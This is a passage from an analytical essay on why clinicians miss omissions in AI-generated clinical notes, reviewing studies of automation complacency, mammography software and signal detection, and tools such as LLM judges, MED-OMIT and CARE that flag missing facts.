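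People may not simply have forgotten the missing causes. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* suggests that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. Each category starts at about 14% in a list of seven but 25% in a list of four, so the remaining faults gain because the list is shorter. If this explains the whole result, the experiments have little bearing on reviewing drafts, because reviewers don't divide 100 points among categories.

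However, Slovic and colleagues also report a second study, in which people who saw a shortened chart gave a lower overall chance that the car would fail to start. The way people divide 100 points doesn't obviously explain this result. The result is also closer to the worry about clinical drafts, that a reviewer who sees few problems in a summary will conclude that the patient has few.

None of these experiments involved anyone checking a clinical text, so applying them to reviewers is an inference. In some ways reviewers have a harder task than the people who saw the shortened charts, because a draft usually has no category for everything it has left out, and the reviewer has to identify the particular missing fact, not just estimate how much is missing. But she may be able to open the patient's full record with one click.

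### Why a finished draft can look complete

Schumacher and colleagues print a GPT-4 draft of the history of a 49-year-old woman, Stephanie, who has felt tired and dizzy for months. Under the usual headings, the draft reports no blood in her stools, no heavy periods and no weight loss, and it covers her heart failure, kidney stones and a colonoscopy three years earlier. But it leaves out her low haemoglobin, which is very likely relevant to her tiredness. Doctors ask about blood in the stools and heavy periods when they look for the cause of a low haemoglobin, so the draft includes the answers to those questions but omits the result that makes them important.

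A rushed human author often leaves signs of a gap, such as an empty box, a question mark or a sentence that stops halfway. A language model tends to write finished sentences even when it has left something out. If the follow-up section of the nodule summary contains an appointment with the family doctor, the reviewer sees no blank space that might remind him of the scan. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on how such drafts look, not on a measured effect on reviewers.

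Satheakeerthy, Jesudason and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern in *LLM-assisted medical documentation*. They had a language model suggest plans for 20 eye clinic patients from incomplete notes. For one patient, the doctor wanted an eye pressure check in a week, while the model suggested continuing the current treatment and reviewing the patient in three months. The suggestion looks like a complete plan, but the researchers rated it unsafe. It isn't strictly an omission, because the notes given to the model did not include the doctor's plan. The researchers argue that subtler gaps, such as a missed interaction between two of a patient's conditions, could pass initial scrutiny because the text remains plausible, but they did not test whether reviewers catch such gaps.

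Some omissions leave clues in the rest of the draft. Schumacher and colleagues group facts that point to the same underlying problem and give each fact a uniqueness score of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of facts in the group. If fever, headache and chills all suggest the same inflammatory response, each scores 1/3, and a reader who sees only two of them can still suspect the inflammatory response. A fact that is the only evidence for a problem scores 1, and if the draft omits it, nothing else in the text suggests the problem. The view that the reader has nothing to check best fits these omissions.

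The clue can also be elsewhere in the draft, as when the nodule summary mentions the repeat scan under imaging but not in the follow-up list. The reviewer has already read about the scan when she reaches the list, so if she asks herself whether the draft covers it, she remembers that it does. Searching the text for "nodule" would seem to confirm this. She might overlook the gap more easily than if the draft had never mentioned the scan. But she could also find it without opening the chart, if she thinks to compare the follow-up list with the rest of the draft.

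### The clinician who was in the room

The main objection to this view is that many reviewers already know what happened. A doctor who checks her own visit note can compare it with her memory of the visit. If the patient mentioned losing weight, the doctor may notice that the note leaves it out. The doctors at UC Davis noticed such gaps, but their reports can't show how many others they had forgotten or overlooked.

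Memory can also save her a lot of work, because she can compare the note with the main things she remembers instead of screening 52 or 110 sentences of transcript. However, she is likely to remember what seemed important during the visit, which may not include a passing remark about a tablet the patient had stopped taking.

A doctor's memory of a visit should become less useful for checking the note as time passes. People forget details and mix up similar events, so a doctor who checks ten notes at the end of a clinic is probably less able to notice an omission than one who checks each note as the patient leaves. How much less able is uncertain, and none of the experiments with circles, cards or car faults measured memory for a consultation. Researchers could measure the effect of delay by asking doctors to list the facts from a recorded visit, either immediately or after six more patients,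 and comparing their lists with the recording.

The draft may also affect which parts of the visit the doctor remembers. People generally find it easier to recognise something in front of them than to recall it without a prompt. If the note includes the wrong dose of ibuprofen, she can recognise the mistake, but if it leaves out the patient's weight loss, she has to recall it herself. Reading the draft refreshes her memory of what it contains, so she might remember the visit more clearly and still not think of the missing fact.

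A doctor who joined the ward this morning has no memory of the patient's stay to compare with the discharge summary. A doctor approving a portal reply may have seen the patient's kidney result last month, but may not remember it among hundreds of others. If reviewers miss omissions mainly because they have nothing to check, they should miss far more omissions than false statements in summaries of long charts they haven't read. The difference should be smaller for short sources and for visits the reviewer attended and remembers well. If reviewers miss both kinds of error equally often even in summaries of long, unread charts, the main reason must be something else.

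## The view that reviewers check too little

On the second view, reviewers miss omissions because they don't compare the draft with its source, or stop partway through. The reviewer who signs the nodule summary, for example, could have opened the CT report in the chart, whose last line recommends the repeat scan. Omissions may be hard to see in a draft alone, but a reviewer who compared it with the source would find many of them. Drafts are usually good, time is short and serious errors are rare, so checking seldom seems worth the effort.

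Deciding to check less can be reasonable. The doctors at UC Davis reported a potentially serious omission in seven of the 356 drafts they rated, or about one in 51. If comparing a note with its transcript took five minutes, a doctor who did it every time would spend over four hours for each one she found, even if she never missed any. She probably adopted the scribe to save time. She also gets little feedback when she checks less. If a discharge summary leaves out a repeat scan and the nodule turns out to be cancer, the hospital doctor who signed the summary may hear about it years later or not at all.

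If this view is right, the same reviewers would find many more omissions when given more time or a reason to expect an error.

### Automation complacency and automation bias

Much of the research on this problem comes from aviation, where pilots monitor systems that rarely fail. Researchers distinguish *automation complacency*, or checking too little, from *automation bias*, or relying on automated advice instead of looking for information oneself. A doctor who skims a discharge summary because the last forty were fine may be complacent. If she accepts its problem list without working out her own, she shows automation bias.

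Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews experiments on complacency and bias and concludes that the two overlap, because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency occurs when people are doing several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A doctor with six discharges to finish and a ringing phone is in this position, and checking a draft that already looks finished is the easiest task to neglect.

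Steady reliability makes people miss more of an automated system's failures. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simple simulator by hand while a program monitored the engine. They caught far fewer of the program's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. People whose only task was to watch the program caught nearly all of its failures.

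A scribe that consistently writes good notes may therefore get less scrutiny than an erratic one, which could cancel out some of the benefit of better software. Suppose a scribe makes 10 omissions per 100 notes and reviewers catch 60% of them, leaving 4. An update reduces the scribe's omissions to 4 per 100 notes, but reviewers relax and catch only 20%, leaving 3.2. The drafts now have 60% fewer omissions, but the signed notes have only 20% fewer. These figures are invented, but they show why a hospital can't work out from a vendor's error rate alone how many errors will reach the record.

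Reviewers who check less are complacent only if errors in the drafts are frequent or harmful enough to warrant more checking. Hospitals rarely have reliable figures on omissions, so this is hard to judge. Some doctors who skim may be checking about as much as the drafts warrant.

### Students who stopped watching the gauges

The closest experimental evidence concerns unflagged misses, where people overlook something because the automation did not point it out. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, also describes the method and results.

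Eighty students worked at a simplified flight display. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid could be wrong or fail to announce an event, but the gauges and map were always accurate.

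The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The low rate without the aid shows that the events were easy to notice for anyone watching. A gauge in the red is visible, unlike a missing sentence, so the students with the aid missed these events because they had stopped looking, not because there was nothing to check.

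Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the result as grounds for alarm about modern cockpits, although the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. The aid improved responses to the events it announced but worsened responses to the few it didn't. A hospital that measured only the average quality of its notes could overlook a similar tradeoff.

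The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. However, those who felt that it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to miss more events (r = 0.44). A correlation among 39 students can't show the cause, but it suggests that people can doubt a system and still leave the work to it. If so, asking doctors whether they trust their scribe may reveal little about how they check its notes.

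Skitka's next experiment tested whether a second person would help. Some of its 144 students worked alone and others worked in pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot shared the monitoring while doing multiplication problems. The pairs did not miss significantly fewer of the events that the aid did not announce than students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions on the display did not significantly reduce misses either. Requiring a second signature on a discharge summary might help just as little if both doctors are busy and each assumes that the other has read the chart.

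### Cancers that the software did not mark

Breast screening offers a test of this view with trained professionals. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram so that the reader won't overlook them. The reader is usually a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer. If the software misses a cancer, the cancer is still on the film, much as the scan recommendation is still in the chart.

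Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They chose sets in which the software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers, about twice its usual share, by marking either nothing or the wrong place. The readers had used the software in an earlier trial, and the researchers made the new films resemble the old ones so that nobody would notice the software's drop in performance.

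The readers recognised only 52% of the cancers. This surprised the researchers, who couldn't tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see, so they showed the same films to 19 other readers without the software's marks. These readers found significantly more cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers that the software had not marked correctly.

The researchers added the second group afterwards, so they could not assign readers at random. The groups may have differed in skill, but the first group, which had the software, included more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), so a difference in qualifications would probably have favoured it.

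The instructions told readers to look at the films before the software's marks. If they did, they may have looked less carefully because they knew the marks were coming. They may also have noticed something suspicious and dismissed it when the software left it unmarked. The same could happen with a draft. A doctor who vaguely remembers a recommendation for another scan might notice that the summary doesn't mention it and conclude from this that it wasn't important.

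The effect also seems to depend on the reader. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the earlier trial, in which 50 readers had assessed 180 mammograms both with and without the software. The original analysis had found no significant effect on average. The reanalysis found that, with the software, the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from normal films were 1.6 percentage points more likely to recognise a cancer among the 45 easier ones, while the six best readers were 14.5 points less likely to recognise one among the 15 hardest.

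That is roughly 32 cancers gained and 13 lost, counted by reading. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers decided how to separate good readers from less good ones, and easy cancers from hard ones, after looking at the data. With only six readers in the top group, the size of their loss is very uncertain. But it makes sense that the best readers had the most to lose, because a reader can be distracted from a difficult cancer only if she would otherwise have found it.

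Newer software has done much better in a large trial. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two people. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%, with no sign of an increase in cancers found between screening rounds. Screening can therefore detect more cancers with less human reading. Readers in the trial may still have overlooked some cancers because the software rated them as harmless, but these losses must have been smaller than the gains in detection.

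Relying on software may also gradually weaken clinicians' own skills and memory. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely, though other changes over the same period could explain the drop. van Zyl similarly argues that psychologists who move from writing notes to lightly editing them may remember their cases less well. Nobody seems to have measured this, but it would matter for omissions because doctors rely on memory to notice gaps in their own visit notes.

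### Following wrong advice

Other experiments examine what clinicians do when the software gives a wrong answer. They are less relevant to omissions, but they show how readily people give up their own judgement. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a rating that supposedly came from AI. When the suggested rating was correct, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%.

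Experience protected the radiologists only partly, but it protected the trainees more in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents read 15 invented breast cases, each a short text with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was misleading. More senior residents hardly changed, with 90.7% right for sound estimates and 89.3% for misleading ones. For cancers, the junior residents gave 23 right answers out of 25 with sound estimates and 12 out of 25 with misleading ones.

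These residents had everything they needed in a short text, and the junior ones still followed the number. But the junior residents were also less skilled, so the experiment can't separate a lack of confidence from a lack of knowledge. Both experiments also compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so some of the drop may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) includes the missing comparison with doctors who couldn't see the AI's suggestions. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o, an older language model, suggested diagnoses in every case, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with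 it 55.8% of the time if the suggestions were visible and 38.8% of the time if they were hidden. Doctors presumably agreed with hidden suggestions because the same symptoms misled both them and the assistant.

Automation bias explains at most about 17 points of the 55.8%, and a difference of that size could have arisen by chance (P = .09). Without the hidden condition, the whole 55.8% would have looked like automation bias. Seeing the suggestions helped overall. Doctors included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

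Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems fair. The evidence includes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians trained in AI literacy, so knowing about the problem may not be enough to prevent it.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

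In several of these experiments, the software was wrong far more often than a product in daily use would be. The residents, for example, saw misleading estimates in half their cases. Rarer errors do less damage in total, but people may be less likely to catch each one.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. This increase in misses is called the *low-prevalence effect*. People who rarely found a tool gave up searching sooner, even though the tools were no harder to see.

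Signal detection theory can describe part of this. In this model, each draft leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. The average is 0 for complete drafts and higher for drafts with an omission, and suspicion varies within each kind with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, which measures how well she can tell the two kinds of draft apart. Her *criterion* is the amount of suspicion at which she stops reading and searches the chart.

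Suppose her sensitivity is 2. With a criterion of 1, she searches the chart for 84% of the drafts that have an omission (hits) and 16% of those that don't (false alarms). If she raises her criterion to 2, the rates fall to 50% and 2%. She has as much reason for suspicion as before, but she now needs more before she searches.

The higher criterion looks better if she simply counts mistakes. The table applies both criteria to 1,000 drafts, 20 of which have a serious omission, close to the rate the UC Davis doctors reported. The last row shows the criterion that gives the fewest total mistakes.

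| Criterion | Omissions that prompt a search (of 20) | Needless searches (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 155 |
| 2 | 10 | 22 |
| 2.95 | 3 | 2 |

The best criterion also depends on how bad each mistake is:

best criterion = sensitivity / 2 + ln(*R* × *K*) / sensitivity

Here *R* is the number of complete drafts for each incomplete one, and *K* is the loss from a needless search divided by the loss from a missed omission. If *R* is 49 and the losses are equal, the best criterion is 1 + ln(49) / 2, or about 2.95. If a missed omission is instead 49 times as bad as a needless search, *R* × *K* is 1 and the best criterion falls to 1. A reviewer who feels the effort of every search but seldom learns of a missed omission will tend to set her criterion too high, even if she is trying to be sensible.

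The model also helps distinguish the first two views. If an omission gives the reader nothing to check, her sensitivity is close to 0. Her hit rate and false-alarm rate are then about the same whatever her criterion, so telling her to be more suspicious would only make her search more charts at random. If she checks too little, her sensitivity is reasonable but her criterion is too high, and more suspicion would help.

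In practice, low sensitivity and too little checking are harder to tell apart. A reviewer who never opens the chart will seem to have low sensitivity because she has little evidence to go on. Researchers would have to measure her sensitivity while she was making a full effort.

### Why complacency would hide omissions more than false statements

Complacency should lead reviewers to miss false statements as well as omissions. A reviewer who doesn't open the chart can't discover that a dose is wrong or that a scan was left out. So checking too little might explain why reviewers miss errors, but not why they would miss omissions in particular.

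The flight-task experiment supports this objection. Besides the six events that the aid failed to announce, there were six occasions when it recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. On average, the students followed the wrong recommendation on 3.92 of these six occasions (65%), whereas they missed 41% of the unannounced events. The two kinds of event differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't precise, but it gives no evidence that the aid's omissions misled students more than its wrong recommendations did.

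Defenders of the view can reply that even a cursory reading can catch a false statement, because it is on the page. A doctor who knows that his patient isn't diabetic can see at a glance that a note is wrong to say she takes insulin, but a glance won't show him a tablet that the note leaves out. Suppose a full comparison with the source would catch 90% of both kinds of error, while a quick read catches 40% of false statements, because they look odd, and 10% of omissions, because the reader happens to remember the missing fact. The same lack of effort then lowers the detection rate by 50 percentage points for false statements and 80 for omissions.

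This reply works best for false statements that look wrong. An invented plan to follow up in two weeks looks normal, and a quick reader will probably accept it. If complacency is the main problem, reviewers should miss plausible false statements nearly as often as omissions, and mainly catch the absurd ones. The reply also partly relies on the first view, since omissions are easier to miss in a quick reading because there is nothing on the page to notice.

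It would therefore help to study the two failures separately. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, does this for decision aids. It links wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, and examines each at the first failure after a run of correct performance. A doctor is in much the same situation when her AI scribe makes its first serious omission after two months of good notes.

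### What an unedited draft can reveal

Hospitals worried about complacency may check how much reviewers edit, because the software already records it. But a reviewer may make few edits because the draft is good or because the review is careless, and either could explain the roughly 15% of notes that the UC Davis doctors left unchanged. A reviewer who makes many edits may only be changing the style.

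The time between opening a draft and signing it is a little more informative, as is whether the reviewer opened the scan report. But a doctor who has just seen the patient may properly check a short note from memory in 30 seconds, while another may leave a draft open for ten minutes because someone called her away.

To judge whether reviewers check enough, a hospital needs to know what the scribe left out. It could compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings before deleting the recordings, and count how many of the scribe's omissions the doctors had corrected. If doctors had corrected most of the serious ones, a large share of unedited notes would not be a concern.

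## The view that software should find the gaps

On the third view, unaided review will always miss too many omissions, either because the draft gives the reviewer nothing to check or because she has no time to search the chart. Software can search the whole chart for every patient. If it found the recommendation for a repeat scan in the CT report but not in the nodule summary, it could show the reviewer the missing sentence. She would then have something to check, as she does with a false statement, and could probably decide in seconds whether to include it.

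This only works if software can detect what a draft leaves out, and the most obvious kind of software is bad at it.

### Language models overlook omissions too

An *LLM judge* is a second language model that reads the source and the draft and reports any errors. Fox and colleagues call this the standard automated check on AI scribes. To test whether such judges detect omissions, they built a benchmark of 500 pairs of notes, each with an intact note and a copy containing one planted error. The copy is missing a fact in 298 pairs and has an added or altered fact in the other 202.

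The researchers worked from transcripts so they could be certain what was missing. One model, which saw no notes, listed the facts that each consultation established, and other models checked the list. The researchers repaired a note until it covered every fact on the list, then removed one. When they tried to delete every trace of a fact, their checks rejected 55 of 126 attempts, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally.

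The researchers tested eight versions of an LLM judge. Some prompts asked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also asked whether the note was complete. The model gave either a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and answered either once or eight times. The main measure was how often it rated the flawed copy below the intact note, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was a false statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

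Even these scores overstate how well a judge would do in practice, where it gets one note and no intact copy to compare it with. One yes/no version flagged 9.6% of the notes with an omission and 8.9% of the intact ones. When the prompt also asked about completeness, the figures rose to 40.3% and 31.8%. In signal detection terms, the added instruction lowered the criterion but left sensitivity close to zero. None of the eight versions could reliably tell the two kinds of note apart while keeping false alarms to 10% or less.

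Fox and colleagues argue that asking a model the open question "Is anything missing?" fails because an omission leaves no text for the model to point to. They cite *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), which gave language models an original document and an edited version side by side. Fox and colleagues report that the models' scores, which account for both errors found and false alarms, were between 86.2% and 99.5% for insertions and an average of 56.9% lower for deletions.

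*AbsenceBench* proposes that models miss omissions because of how they process text. A transformer, the design behind most language models, weighs pieces of text against each other using a numerical label, called a key, attached to each piece. A deleted sentence has no key, so the model has nothing to weigh. When the researchers put a marker in each gap, the models recovered much of the lost performance, which supports this explanation. A hospital can't use the same fix, because anyone who knew where to put the marker would already have found the omission.

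Some of the weakness may be due to limited budgets. Fox and colleagues ran the eight versions without letting the model reason before it answered, to match what they think evaluation budgets allow. Letting one version reason at length raised its omission score from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of the pairs. The choice of model also matters. The main tests used a GPT model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, given one of the same prompts, flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and only 2.1% of the intact ones. It still scored much lower on omissions (0.68) than on false statements (0.96), so a better model seems to help without removing the difference.

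### Checking one fact at a time

The alternative is a *closed check*, which tests whether the draft contains a named fact, such as a particular drug allergy. Software can generate these checks by first listing the facts in the source.

Schumacher and colleagues did this in 2023 with MED-OMIT, which they designed to compare how well different language models summarise a patient's history. GPT-4 lists the facts in a conversation and identifies those missing from the written history. It also drafts up to ten possible diagnoses and works out which facts support or contradict each one. A missing fact counts as 1 if it is critical to the diagnosis, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise, unless its uniqueness score is higher. In Stephanie's history, the missing haemoglobin result scored 1 and her slightly reduced heart function 0.5. Three other facts, including the trip to Vermont, scored 0.1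 each, bringing the total to 1.8.

Three doctors reviewed 330 of these judgements. They agreed with MED-OMIT 80% of the time about whether the history omitted a fact and 89.3% of the time about how important the fact was. However, they saw some of the software's answers already filled in and had to change any they disagreed with, which probably raised the agreement.

Fox and colleagues used the same idea to flag individual notes. In their pipeline, one model lists the important facts from the transcript alone, about 39 per consultation. Another removes weak or duplicate entries and grades the rest for severity. A model then searches the note for each fact, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is absent. On the benchmark, it flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the intact ones. It detected more of the critical omissions, 39.7%.

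Much of the benefit comes from judging each fact separately instead of combining the results into a percentage. On average, intact notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The averages are close because one missing fact in 38 hardly changes the total. On a subset of the pairs, a cut-off based on this percentage detected 7.6% of the notes with an omission. The rule about critical facts used the same checks and detected 20.6%, with the same number of false alarms.

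Their other method came about partly by accident. They had used an automated optimiser to rewrite the judge's prompt, and the best version included an instruction to list the transcript's facts and then look for each one in the note. The prompt achieved little until the researchers let the model reason at length, which let it follow the instruction. The model then flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and 6.2% of the intact ones, counting any score below a perfect 10 as a flag. This method cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But it produces only a score, so a reviewer who receives an 8 still has to compare the note with the transcript, whereas the pipeline's output identifies the fact to look for.

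A list of facts helps more when the judge must give an answer for each one. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, its omission score rose from 0.570 to 0.634. With a separate verdict on every fact, it reached 0.786. The list therefore accounts for about 30% of the gain.

Both methods miss nearly all omissions when the fact still appears elsewhere in the note. Of the benchmark's 57 such cases, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. Across the full set, the remaining mention was under a different heading in 55 of 61 cases. The nodule summary, for example, mentions the repeat scan only under imaging, so a closed check finds the scan and passes the note. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this.

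The pipeline is also poor at detecting false statements. For example, it can miss an invented follow-up appointment because the invention doesn't remove any fact from the note. A hospital that used the pipeline would need a separate check for false statements.

### What these rates mean for 1,000 notes

Suppose a group of clinics produces 1,000 notes and 180 have an omission, the rate the UC Davis doctors reported. If the single prompt performed as it did on the benchmark, it would flag about 66 of the 180 and miss 114. It would also raise about 51 false alarms among the 820 complete notes, so a little over half of its flags would be correct.

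The absence of a flag should reassure a reviewer very little. About 883 notes would have no flag, and 114 of them, or 13%, would still have an omission, compared with 18% of all notes.

These figures hold only if real notes resemble the benchmark. Fox and colleagues tested this on 261 notes from their census of commercial scribes, 87 with a verified omission and 174 with no verified error. Both methods flagged far more notes of each kind than on the benchmark. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a verified omission and 44.2% of the others, because real notes are generally less complete than the benchmark's intact notes and score a perfect 10 less often. When the researchers reset the prompt's threshold on the real notes, the figures fell to 32.2% and 5.2%, but they did not reset the pipeline. The table applies each pair of rates to the same 1,000 notes.

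| Method and where its rates come from | Omissions flagged (of 180) | Omissions missed | False alarms (of 820) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, benchmark | 44 | 136 | 22 |
| Single prompt, benchmark | 66 | 114 | 51 |
| Pipeline, real notes | 93 | 87 | 184 |
| Single prompt, real notes | 153 | 27 | 362 |
| Single prompt, real notes, threshold reset | 58 | 122 | 43 |

The false-alarm figures for real notes are probably too high, because the census used a strict standard and may have cleared some notes that do have omissions. The detection figures may also be too high, because language models originally found the 87 verified omissions and may be good at finding them again.

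The new methods also had less of an advantage on real notes. The best of the eight ordinary judges flagged 29.9% of the notes with a verified omission and 9.8% of the others, so the single prompt mainly helped by halving the false alarms. The pipeline's flags were often specific, though. It flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of them the flagged fact matched the one in the census, according to an automated comparison of the wording.

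The researchers sell evaluation tools and designed the pipeline themselves, so an independent test would be valuable. They asked a physician to review ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without saying which had given which verdict. The physician sided with the pipeline every time, but was also a co-author. The team has published the benchmark and its prompts, so others can at least check the main results.

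### Setting a limit on what the software may miss

Fox and colleagues mostly aim for few false alarms and accept that they will miss many omissions. Bedi and colleagues instead start by limiting missed omissions. The user of their software, CARE, chooses what share it may miss on average, and CARE shows the reviewer as many source sentences as it needs to stay within that limit.

A language model scores every source sentence on importance, which is how much it belongs in a good summary, and on coverage, which is how fully the draft already includes it. The model rates each sentence five times as 0, 0.5 or 1, and CARE averages the ratings. It shows the reviewer the sentences that score high enough on importance and low enough on coverage.

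In one consultation, a doctor told a 58-year-old man with heart failure that he had no vision problems after cataract surgery. The summary mentioned the surgery but not the result. The doctor's sentence scored 0.5 for importance and 0 for coverage, so CARE showed it. CARE picked out six of the conversation's 38 turns, including the two that counted as omissions. The summary already covered the other four.

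The two thresholds have to be set together. Suppose an importance threshold keeps 85% of the true omissions, which just meets a 15% limit on misses. Adding a coverage threshold that keeps 80% of those leaves 68%, so the software misses 32%. When Bedi and colleagues set the importance threshold first and then added an arbitrary coverage threshold, the average share missed rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, depending on the dataset.

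CARE instead starts with 441 pairs of thresholds, ordered in advance from the most permissive to the most restrictive. It tests each pair on documents whose omissions are already labelled, and stops at the first pair for which it can't show, with 95% confidence, that the average share missed is no more than 15%. Of the pairs that passed, it uses the one that gives reviewers the fewest sentences to read. The test needs at least 19 labelled documents because, even if the software missed nothing in *n* documents, the lowest possible *p*-value would be 0.85ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 when *n* is 19.

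The guarantee is useful, but it limits only an average across documents, and documents with no omissions count as zero. Any particular summary can do much worse. Among long documents, between 56% and 94% had at least one omission that CARE did not show. The guarantee also applies only if new documents resemble the ones used to set the thresholds. A hospital that introduced a new summary tool or extended CARE to another specialty would need to set the thresholds again.

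Most importantly, the guarantee depends on who decides what counts as an omission. GPT-5 supplied the labels, using one human-written summary of each document as a guide. When Bedi and colleagues applied the same thresholds to 15 consultations that two clinicians had labelled, CARE missed an average of 6.7% of the omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, because the clinicians disagreed about which facts mattered. Calibration can't settle that disagreement, although a hospital could calibrate with its own clinicians' labels instead of GPT-5's.

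A low miss rate requires a lot of reading. With the limit set at 15%, CARE showed reviewers the following amounts of text per document.

| Source | Source sentences shown as possible omissions | Share of the source | Draft sentences flagged as possibly unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 2.1 | 26% | 1.2 |
| Consultation | 15.2 | 29% | 3.7 |
| Hospital record | 71.4 | 62% | 2.3 |
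| Hospital notes for a discharge summary | 235.8 | 66% | 8.1 |
| Biomedical research article | 122.4 | 72% | 1.0 |

The highest share, 72%, is for research articles, but the clinical figures are hardly better. A doctor checking a discharge summary would have to verify about eight draft sentences and read 236 of the 358 source sentences for possible omissions, which is still too many for a quick check. CARE is least helpful for long charts that the reviewer hasn't read, where she needs it most. It looks more practical for visit notes, where she would have about 15 sentences to consider.

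A hospital could accept a higher miss rate in return for less reading, or use software that separates important from unimportant sentences more accurately. The scoring is fairly cheap, at an estimated 3 cents per consultation and 87 cents per discharge summary.

### What clinicians did with the flags

Bedi and colleagues also ran a small randomised trial. Three clinicians completed 75 reviews of AI-written summaries of consultations and hospital stays, 37 with CARE's flags and 38 without. They highlighted any important source sentences missing from the summary, then edited the summary.

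Without flags, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions. With flags, 79.0% were either highlighted by the clinician or shown by CARE. Reviews took 11.3 minutes with flags and 11.4 without.

The 79.0% includes omissions that CARE flagged but the clinician did not highlight. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, a difference that could have arisen by chance (*p* = .08). They may not have highlighted sentences that CARE had already flagged, in which case 60.3% understates what they noticed. But some may also have read a flag and ignored it. With CARE, clinicians probably noticed between 60.3% and 79.0% of the omissions.

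The trial offers a rough test of whether flags cause automation complacency. If the clinicians had relied on CARE to do the searching, they should have found few of the omissions that it did not flag. CARE alone showed 56.7%, leaving 43.3%. The clinicians found omissions equal to 22.3% of the total beyond CARE's flags, and

22.3 / 43.3 = 0.515

so they found about half of what the software had missed. This is close to the 50.4% that they found without any help, and gives no sign that they stopped looking.

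The calculation is approximate because each percentage is an average over reviews with different numbers of omissions. The comparison also assumes that the unflagged omissions were about as easy to find as the rest. If they were easier, the clinicians may have become somewhat less thorough without the comparison revealing it. All three also knew they were in a study of omissions and had been told to search for them. A doctor who has used the same software for six months and has six discharges to finish may behave more like the mammogram readers who overlooked cancers that their software had not marked.

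The more omissions the software finds, the more complacent reviewers can become before it stops helping. Suppose reviewers find 50% of omissions unaided and act on every correct flag. They would catch more with software that flags 57%, even if they stopped searching themselves. Software that flags 37% would help only if they still found at least 21% of the rest, since 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.21 is about 0.50.

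Appendix N of the CARE paper gives further reasons for caution. All three clinicians in the trial were co-authors. The flags came from an earlier version of the software that can't be reproduced from the current scores, so the trial did not test the thresholds behind the guarantee. The average also hides large differences between the clinicians. Without the flags, two found 70% and 63% of the omissions, and the third found 20%. With the flags, the third clinician's coverage rose by 48 points, and the others' rose by 14 and 22.

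The appendix also reports that editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without CARE, based on GPT-5's relabelling of 70 edited summaries. With CARE, clinicians saw more omissions, but there is no sign that they put more of the missing facts back.

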